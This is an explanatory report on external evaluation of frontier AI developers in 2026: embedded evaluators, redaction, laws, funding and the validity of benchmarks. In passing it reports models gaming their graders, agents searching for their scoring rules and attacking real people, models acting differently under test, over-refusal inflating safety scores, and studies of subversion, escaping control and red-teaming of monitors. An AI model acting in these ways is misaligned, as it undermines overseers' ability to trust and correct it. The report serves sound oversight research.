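METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't form their own view. The bigger problem is that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained significantly uncertain despite their excellent access. More access won't fix that without better methods.

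OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses what happens inside models), and they differ a lot in size and purpose.

| Evaluator | Developer | Staff and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | One month, February to March 2026 | Whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment |
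| METR | Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | Risks from Anthropic's models, including faster AI research |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
| METR | OpenAI | Two intended assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; its monitoring systems |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
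| Goodfire | OpenAI | Embedded interpretability researchers | Model internals, to help monitor and debug training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewarded subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened while staff were using models inside the company, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) presents these as claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence before it can safely continue.

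An outsider could check some of these claims more easily than others. A single confirmed case would disprove the claim that no model has ever attempted subversion in internal use, but no search of the records could prove it, because the monitors may have missed something. The claim that people would notice subversive reasoning is easier to study, because Apollo could insert known examples into ordinary records and count how many the monitors catch.

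Transluce's pilot is the only one devoted to the quality of a developer's tests, so it is foundational evaluation research done inside a company. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of whether OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can also run some of their own tests.

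Six weeks should be enough to find types of deception that the tests don't cover, or incorrectly scored transcripts. It's too short to learn whether a good score predicts how a model behaves months after release. The pilot also starts just before the Christmas holidays. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says that it isn't independent. OpenAI chooses which tests Transluce's staff may review and decides on any request for more. Apollo's team can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

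Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An evaluator may not know what to ask for, and Von Arx said that employees "tell you what you're missing."

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and they have a process for confirming with the company what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims.

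The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But he argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI didn't mention that promise. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat, though he hopes the pilot will lead to something broader.

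Mowshowitz is right about the gap between the pledge and the agreements, but a narrow scope has some advantages. Six people who try to examine everything at OpenAI will probably establish very little, while Apollo's four questions give its team something definite to prove or disprove. The scope becomes a problem when the company uses it to keep evaluators away from where trouble is likely. METR's planned study of the training run seems a reasonable compromise, since OpenAI would choose the run but METR would set its own priorities within it.

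Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it's weak evidence of outside scrutiny.

None of these agreements lets an evaluator stop a release, though Transluce can take its concerns to OpenAI's board committee on safety, whose members have authority over the company's leadership. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The developers therefore remain responsible for the release decision and for most of the testing behind it.

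### How much assurance should an audit give?

Evaluators get different kinds of access, so readers need to know how far to trust each result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess one system, while those at the higher levels check more for themselves and examine the whole organisation.

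AAL-1 matches best practice as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on company statements and examine the company's risks more broadly. METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than the narrower OpenAI pilots do. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

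These levels measure how much an auditor has checked, not whether the tests are valid. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test correctly and reported every score honestly, and still learn little about the danger if the tests measured the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues do want auditors to protect the validity of their evaluations. They also call for investment in research to make the two highest levels possible, but mainly in new ways of auditing rather than studies of existing tests.

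They also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. This would suit frontier AI, where a developer can change a model or the software around it within days of an audit. But somebody has to notice the change, so the auditor would need continuing access.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, divides outside assessment by purpose. An assessor can confirm the developer's work, test its conclusions by a different method, or supply expertise and staff the developer lacks. Transluce's pilot is an example of confirmation, Apollo's own tests at OpenAI would use a different method, and much of Goodfire's work supplies expertise.

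Confirmation can include reviewing whether the developer's tests measure what the developer says they do. The Forum's examples include whether capture-the-flag exercises test real attacking skill or only puzzle-solving, and whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. It notes that such reviews are most valuable early, while the developer can still change the test. If a reviewer finds that the main test is invalid during a short pre-deployment window, the developer must either delay release or decide based on bad evidence.

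So the industry's own account of outside testing includes research on validity. But the Forum leaves each developer to decide which assessment it needs, and a developer that is overconfident in its own tests has little reason to commission a review of them.

### What the laws require

American states have begun to write independent verification organisations (IVOs) into law. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares the main laws and proposals as of October 2026.

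| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Law, July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, from 2028 |
| **California SB 813** | Law, September 2026 | Lets organisations apply for IVO status, which they must have by 2028; developers need not use them |
| **California AB 1405** | Law, September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
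| **Connecticut HB 5222** | Law, May 2026 | Sets up a voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs |
| **Great American AI Act** | Federal draft, June 2026 | Would have IVOs licensed by CAISI audit frontier models twice a year |
| **FRONTIER AI Act** | Federal bill, July 2026 | Would require very large frontier developers to undergo assessment every six months |

Of the four state laws in the table, only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo an outside audit, and the first audit isn't due until 2028. California has so far set rules mainly for evaluators. Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the state's earlier law on frontier AI, SB 53, relies on companies to design their own risk management and gives government bodies power to verify their claims. That approach has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, but the researchers argue that California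 needs a stronger supply of evaluation and assessment to make it work.

None of the provisions that Kalkar and colleagues list assigns or funds research into whether the tests are valid. The FRONTIER AI Act comes closest, because it would ask CAISI to develop evaluation frameworks and standards. But CAISI's small budget leaves little room for research, and the same bill would have CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, license the IVOs. In California, an organisation seeking IVO status must show "documented methods", but documenting a method does not show that it is valid.

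This gap could do harm once verification has legal effects. In Connecticut, a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. If the test is invalid, a court may give weight to a meaningless score. The draft Great American AI Act would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would protect evaluators that used careless methods as well as those sued by companies angry about a bad result.

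Some proposals set a standard that current tests can't meet. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. To support such a finding, an evaluator would have to connect a test score to real-world events, which is where most evaluations today are weakest.

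Kalkar and colleagues propose sharing the work of validation. Academic labs, measurement institutes and similar bodies would study the methods and publish their findings. Each IVO would have to justify its choice of method for the question it is testing, and the body that licenses IVOs would check the justification. If no reliable method exists, the IVO would have to disclose this, and "insufficient evidence" would count as a valid result.

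The proposal cites nuclear power as a precedent. American regulators expect companies to compare their reactor models' predictions with experimental data. For AI, the equivalent would be checking pre-release test results against developers' records of later use. Part of a compulsory industry fund would pay for reusable methods and training. The proposal would provide more than any of the listed laws or bills, but it would need new legislation and several institutions that don't yet exist.

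Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### Are there enough evaluators?

Apollo's pilot uses six people for four months to study one kind of risk at one company. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A team of six for each kind of risk at each of five developers would require 120 specialists. Kalkar and colleagues describe the current pool of specialists as small, with a large overlap between independent evaluators and the companies' own staff and contractors.

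Testing models before release takes even more people. If a team spends 20 working days testing each model, the period considered appropriate under the EU's Code of Practice, and five more writing the report, it can cover ten models in a year of about 250 working days. Anthropic and OpenAI released at least four models in September 2026 alone. Three came out on the same day, so one team could have properly tested only one of them before release.

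Automation can relieve some of this pressure. Gray Swan, for instance, runs the same tests on dozens of models. But people still have to investigate surprising results, and every new system may need a new setup. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face pointed out in October that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, and that testing a complete agent remains expensive.

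METR's workload shows how concentrated the field has become. In the autumn of 2026 it had six people at Anthropic, was preparing two assessments at OpenAI, and had a tentative plan to repeat its study of four companies. AISI also planned to have METR review the July incident in its own tests. If METR's methods miss a problem, several companies and a government institute may miss it too. Kalkar and colleagues cite a similar worry that evaluators and company staff move in the same circles, think about AI risk in similar ways and may overlook the same things.

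All this work competes with research for time. METR also produces a graph of how long a task AI models can complete, which Wiblin calls the most watched measure of AI progress. A study of whether success on METR's tasks predicts success at ordinary work has no deadline, so it is likely to be delayed when a developer offers early access to a new model.

Working closely with a developer can also make research possible. Apollo and OpenAI jointly found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what they think their grader wants over what users or the company's leadership want. This general result about training bears directly on the agents that searched for their scoring rules in July. Apollo could not have produced it by testing only finished models. But a team that must deliver reports on one company's safety claims will have little time for such studies unless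 the agreement reserves time for them.

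## Who is free to publish, and who pays?

An evaluator can reach its own conclusions about a company and still be unable to show anyone the evidence. METR faced this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up research there. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic controlled the evidence.

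"Independent" can refer to four freedoms: to choose what to test, to interpret the result, to publish it, and to continue testing. METR was free to interpret what it saw. It was less free to choose what to study because Anthropic could decline individual requests, though it got more access than it had expected. It could publish its conclusions but not most of its best evidence. It can continue only while Anthropic is willing, since no law yet requires the company to give METR access.

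AEF-1, the voluntary standard that Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for an external evaluation. According to a summary by Adan and colleagues, evaluators should have:

- open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internals
- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

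The standard also covers openness about methods. These conditions suit a test of a particular model. They fit METR's study less well, because METR worked from records and interviews and never asked to use Anthropic's unreleased models. They also apply to one evaluation at a time, so an evaluator could meet all of them for one evaluation and lose its access before the next.

### What a developer can remove from a report

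In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It published its original review alongside an updated one, which took account of the changes Anthropic planned to make, and told readers to rely on the original.

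The terms of such reviews have varied. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of their text. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes after its feedback but did not change their conclusions.

A statement that the company removed nothing from a review is reassuring about that review, but published reviews can't show how often a company uses a veto, because a vetoed review never appears. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, three of them critical, and the company blocks two of the critical ones. The public sees eight reviews, only one of them critical, and the evaluators can truthfully state in each that the company removed nothing.

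Anthropic had agreed to better terms by November. It could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic had no veto over METR's risk analysis.

| Evaluation | What the developer could hold back | What the evaluator could disclose |
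|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies (February to March 2026) | Non-public evidence that it had not approved | Its conclusions, and where missing evidence mattered |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section (October 2026) | Any part, or the whole review | The terms, and that Anthropic had removed nothing |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research speed (November 2026) | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether it mattered |
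| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI (from November 2026) | Publication follows agreed disclosure periods | The conditions and limits of its work |

Even so, readers saw less of the evidence in November than these better terms might suggest. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks, with staff time equal to two and a half full-time people. When evaluators investigate more deeply, more of their evidence is likely to be secret. The October reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, so the company had much less to remove.

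The missing evidence mattered because the result was uncertain. METR's main analysis found that the scores of Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR thought most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Most of the team settled on about twice the old rate, partly because of evidence that the public can't see. A reader who thinks 1.3 times is more likely can't check whether that evidence would change their mind.

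METR's right to describe confidential material was still useful. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it might plausibly have exceeded that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it made the company seem further from the threshold than it was, and only someone who had seen both versions could point this out.

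### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments provide for publication and responsible disclosure periods, dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods. A disclosure period makes sense for a vulnerability in a monitoring system, but it can delay a finding until it no longer affects a decision. With a 30-day period, for example, a problem found 10 days before a release would become public 20 days after it.

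OpenAI also agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Such explanations reveal few of the company's secrets and prevent a common misunderstanding about how much Apollo examined. If Apollo reports that it found no attempt at subversion, readers need to know whether it searched all the internal records or a sample that OpenAI picked.

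Apollo had already spoken about such limits by early December, saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Researchers at the safety research group Nightingale said the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. It is much better to learn about this risk at the start of a four-month project than from a footnote at the end.

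Transluce took a similar precaution. Before the pilot began, it announced what it planned to assess, what it expected to publish and what conditions its staff would work under. If its report later omits a planned topic, readers will know to ask why.

### The case for keeping some evidence secret

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The first reason is very strong for a working method of getting round a safeguard, for example. Publishing the method would help attackers a lot, but would tell other readers little more than a statement that it works.

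Commercial secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic said it had aimed the November redactions at confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic has a financial interest in keeping its lead over competitors, but its chief executive had also called for the industry to slow down, and publishing a way to do faster research would speed it up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made both arguments on X and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. However, a company could give the same explanation for redacting evidence it found embarrassing.

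Giving secrets to evaluators also carries a risk, because criminals can attack the evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to get internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes they reached no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and invested more in security. It is therefore sensible for a developer to keep its most valuable records on its own machines.

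An outside reviewer can check whether a developer's redactions are reasonable. In October 2025, METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report and found the redactions justified on balance. In March 2026, METR (2026) judged the redactions in another report more systematically, using four criteria. For its November study, METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

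These checks help, but the public still has to trust METR, which itself wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A second evaluator, perhaps a government institute, could read the same confidential evidence and publish its own conclusion. If the two disagreed, the public would learn, without seeing the evidence, that it was ambiguous.

Redaction does more harm to foundational evaluation research than to decision-oriented testing. The executives who decide on a release can read the full report. Researchers who want to know whether METR's method works need the data to repeat the analysis, vary the assumptions and try the method elsewhere. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. METR's study, published six weeks later, is a good example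 of the problem.

### Can company staff talk to evaluators?

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

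Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, but other employees may still have concluded that talking to an evaluator could get them fired.

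The dismissals didn't end METR's work with OpenAI. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's November protocols also include rules on discussions with employees. Clear rules could protect staff by telling them what they may share. But under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI decides in advance whom the evaluators may talk to freely, so an employee with a complaint about the company would probably need another way to raise it.

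### Institutes and universities

Government institutes don't need a developer's permission to form a judgement, but their agreements with developers and their governments' security rules limit what they publish. The American centre has stopped publishing its reports.

AISI publishes much more, but withholding a result has the same effect on research whether a company or a government does it. Institutes could reduce the damage by announcing each completed test, even when they can't release the result, so that researchers at least know how many results are missing.

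University researchers who use open models or ordinary commercial access have the most freedom to publish, since no developer has to approve their papers. But Adan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers who probe commercial models risk losing access or facing legal threats. This has led to calls for a "safe harbour", a promise by companies not to punish good-faith testing.

### How money can affect a finding

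An evaluator can help a client without falsifying anything. In the earlier example of a danger line at 20%, testers who stopped at 10 million tokens would clear a model that testers with twice the budget would flag. An evaluator that hoped for another contract could honestly report the lower figure and add that its budget was limited. Evaluators make many similar choices, including which prompts to try and how to describe an ambiguous transcript, and a slight preference for good news could affect all of them.

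Direct payment puts the most obvious pressure on evaluators, especially if the company can hire someone else next time. Kalkar and colleagues point out that avoiding payment doesn't solve the problem. Outside evaluations usually happen because a company either pays for them or agrees to take part, and in both cases the company sets the terms. Even when it doesn't pay, it can restrict what evaluators report or stop taking part.

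METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. METR says its funders include foundations, individual donors and AISI, and that it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. But it uses large amounts of free tokens from developers.

These tokens are worth less to METR than to a small research group. METR's *Updates* report that it raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could easily pay the $30,000 for 3,000 long cyber runs itself. A university group with a $100,000 grant would have to spend almost a third of it on the same runs. Free credits could therefore put much more pressure on the group than on METR.

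However, no grant can buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records, so losing access would hurt METR badly. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR nearly meets the financial condition. But its embedded team uses Anthropic's equipment, workspace and tools, so it can hardly avoid depending on the company operationally while the work lasts.

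Public money can create conflicts too. AISI helps fund METR and chose it to review the July incident in which AISI's tests led agents to attack real people. METR has many other donors, which reduces the pressure, and its policy is to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. A review by someone AISI doesn't fund would still be more convincing.

### Separating who pays from who evaluates

Kalkar and colleagues want independent verification organisations to be financially independent of the companies they check without burdening taxpayers. They propose separating payment from evaluation through a compulsory industry fund that would pay qualified evaluators.

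The fund would work best if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator. If the developer could pick any organisation from an approved list, those organisations would have a reason to be lenient even though the fund paid them. The developer would also still control access unless the law gave evaluators a right to it.

A field experiment from another industry supports changing both how evaluators are paid and how they are chosen. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central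 pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

This is better evidence than any general argument about incentives, because the researchers compared factories under the two systems. But they changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether the central pool would have been enough without the repeat measurements. Inspectors could also check the factory auditors accurately by measuring a chimney's emissions again, but AI evaluation has no such check because nobody can yet measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

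Some parts of an AI evaluation are easier to check. The fund could pay a second team to rerun a random tenth of the cyber tests, or to reread a sample of transcripts without knowing how the first evaluator had scored them. Random assignment would be difficult at present, because so few organisations can do the work that METR would be chosen repeatedly.

The cost looks manageable. The 120 specialists needed to cover four kinds of risk at five developers would cost $48 million a year if each cost $400,000, including overheads. METR alone secured commitments for more than that in half a year, although it may spend the money over several years. Finding the specialists and deciding who controls the money seem harder than raising it.

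Kalkar and colleagues also worry about the current enthusiasm for embedded evaluators. They argue that if evaluators mostly work inside companies and on company terms, people will come to see outside evaluation as a service to developers. That risk is real, but evaluators in a company office can still answer to someone outside the company, as on-site bank supervisors do. Where evaluators work matters less than who can remove them and who receives their findings.

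### Who controls a joint test?

Public institutes that test models together also differ in what they control. Adan and colleagues describe these differences with a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. They divide power into design authority, which is control over what to test and how, and infrastructure authority, which is control over computing, data, funding and model access. Combining the two gives four arrangements.

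| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | Kenya's AI Safety Institute |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others | AfroBench, a benchmark for African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | At least partly the evaluator, but with little room to expand | Lelapa AI, a South African company |
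| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU's AI Office |

The researchers searched public documents for African evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidates, assessed 47 in detail and kept 12. Ten of these tested models or benchmarks. The other two examined existing work: one criticised a medical benchmark, and the other reviewed studies of AI in African universities. These two were among the few in which Africans had full control over the framework, probably because the work didn't require running any models.

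The twelve projects alone couldn't show whether the problem was a shortage of resources in Africa or the way people organise shared evaluations. To find out, Adan and colleagues coded the role of all ten member institutes in the international network's three published joint exercises. Most members are from rich countries, but the work was unevenly divided. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but the documents contain no record of it running a model.

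The EU's AI Office also had a limited role, which suggests that money is only part of the explanation. But three exercises are too few to separate the effect of a country's wealth from the effects of its experience, staff or preferences. An institute may have chosen a small role because it was busy, or done work that nobody recorded.

One of Adan and colleagues' headline findings is that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This finding is also less informative than it looks, because it follows largely from the definitions. Their definition of independence includes being able to continue testing without a provider's approval, and an evaluator whose provider can withdraw its resources fails that condition almost automatically.

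The coding rules also affect the results. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count credits from a provider as only partial control. This is reasonable for a single project, but a group with a one-year grant may have to stop when it ends, while another may receive credits from a generous company for a decade.

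Coding documents in this way can show who did the recorded work and who held the resources, but not whether a different arrangement would have produced more accurate results. A joint exercise could test this if Kenya's institute had the budget and model access to repeat part of it with its own scoring rules. The network could then have Kiswahili speakers check both sets of scores.

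## What have academics contributed to making evaluations valid?

Having Kiswahili speakers check the international network's scores would be a small validity study. Academics have done much larger ones, mostly on public benchmarks and often with co-authors from companies or government institutes. They have found many faults in existing tests, and ways to find more with few resources. They have much less evidence on whether a score predicts what a model does once people use it.

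### From a score to a claim

In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues from MIT, Stanford and Cornell Tech divide a validity study into three steps: state the claim, state what the test measured, and assess the evidence that connects the two. They ask for more evidence the further the claim goes beyond what the test measured.

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. To claim that a model will do well on more questions like these, researchers mainly need to check that the questions cover the subject (content validity) and that the result holds in other settings (external validity). To claim that the model would also pass a doctoral qualifying exam, they can compare scores on the two tests (criterion validity) without needing a theory of scientific reasoning. A claim about scientific reasoning itself also requires construct validity, because nobody can measure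 scientific reasoning directly. The table applies all five types of validity to the claim that a high GPQA score shows scientific reasoning.

| Type | What supports the claim | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Content** | Experts wrote the questions | A map of each field showing which topics the questions leave out |
| **Criterion** | Human experts' scores, about 65%, give a standard of comparison | Evidence that scores predict results in graduate exams or later scientific work |
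| **Construct** | Experts do much better than non-experts who can use Google | Evidence that separates reasoning from knowledge and memory, and agreement with other tests of reasoning |
| **External** | The format resembles academic exams | Results with open-ended questions and in other settings |
| **Consequential** | A valid score could help people choose models for research or teaching | Guidance to stop people replacing scientists with a model that is only good at multiple choice |

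These ratings take a lot of judgement. *Measurement to Meaning* calls GPQA's generalisability unverified, because nobody had compared GPQA with other multiple-choice science tests. In a later policy brief on the same framework, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that GPQA does generalise to other graduate-level assessments. Stating the claim and the evidence separately makes such disagreements easy to spot but doesn't settle them.

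The framework also lacks a rule for combining the ratings. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds one for studies of whether AI agents might escape human control. The paper uses only construct, content and external validity, and treats a claim as speculative if the evidence on any of the three is insufficient. This rule is strict but sensible, because covering a topic thoroughly can't make up for measuring the wrong thing.

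Release decisions often depend on inferring from a low score that a model lacks an ability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this inference is valid only if a model must be able to do the test task before it can do the dangerous one. A model might fail every software-exploitation task and still get into a company's network by tricking an employee. Most academic validity studies examine high scores or rankings, so they help less with this problem.

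### What benchmark makers leave out

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark makers provide evidence of validity. The team came mostly from universities, with AISI also among its affiliations. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, to 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose and reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

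About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The choice of questions can limit what a test measures in ways that are easy to miss. Students take the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME questions therefore doesn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

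Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that the definitions are weak because AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept, such as "reasoning", to a test. Social scientists would first spell out what the concept includes and then design a test to match.

Bean and colleagues' percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also counts only what papers reported, so a benchmark whose paper gives no evidence of validity may still be valid. It leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, including many used in release decisions, so its criticism applies mainly to academic research.

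### Finding faults in the pattern of answers

Item response theory, a method from human testing, helps researchers examine each question separately. In a common version, the chance that a model passes a question is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a question has b = 1 and a = 2, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 pass it 12%, 50% and 88% of the time, respectively. Researchers estimate all these values together from a record of which models passed which questions.

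In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. Two of the four authors worked independently and two at AISI, and the team used only public interfaces. Three underlying abilities explained 77% of the variation between models: refusal strictness, truthfulness and what they call contextual harm.

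HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward models for refusing harmful requests, ranked models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses more of everything can therefore raise its average safety score while becoming less useful, and a developer that reports one overall safety score hides this trade-off.

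The method also cut the cost of testing by 97–99%. About ten questions, each chosen in light of the model's earlier answers, were enough to reproduce the rankings on these three benchmarks with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. But a shorter test built this way still has the faults of the full benchmark.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also looked for models that behave differently when they know they are being tested. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones is suspicious, even if its total score looks normal. The researchers told some models to be extra cautious in one category of harm and others to be extra cautious after a trigger phrase. Their check flagged 90% of the first group and 97% of the second, but also 10% of normal models. If 1 model in 100 behaved this way, the check would flag about 11 of the 100, at most one of them correctly. The check is still useful for deciding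 which models to examine more closely, though a model trained to avoid detection might be harder to catch than one following a prompt.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a related method to find wrong answer keys. Stronger models usually agree with the key more often than weaker ones, so if they agree with it less often on a question, the key is probably wrong. Land and Bikel, who work at the AI company Writer, tested this on 114 models and seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled.

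That figure depends partly on agreement among models, because a language model classified labels as wrong after comparing several strong models' judgements. But some errors are obvious to a human. In one item, the answer labelled as better claimed that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. Land and Bikel also found old errors in newer benchmarks whose makers had reused the questions. A ranking like this could have shown OpenAI's reviewers where to start when they repaired SWE-bench.

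### Automated graders

If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they later excluded. Most of the team were at universities, and several worked at Microsoft Research. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another fairly well, but no better than they agreed with knowledge benchmarks. Safety benchmarks often disagreed even when they shared a subject, such as refusal or bias, and some of their correlations were close to zero or negative.

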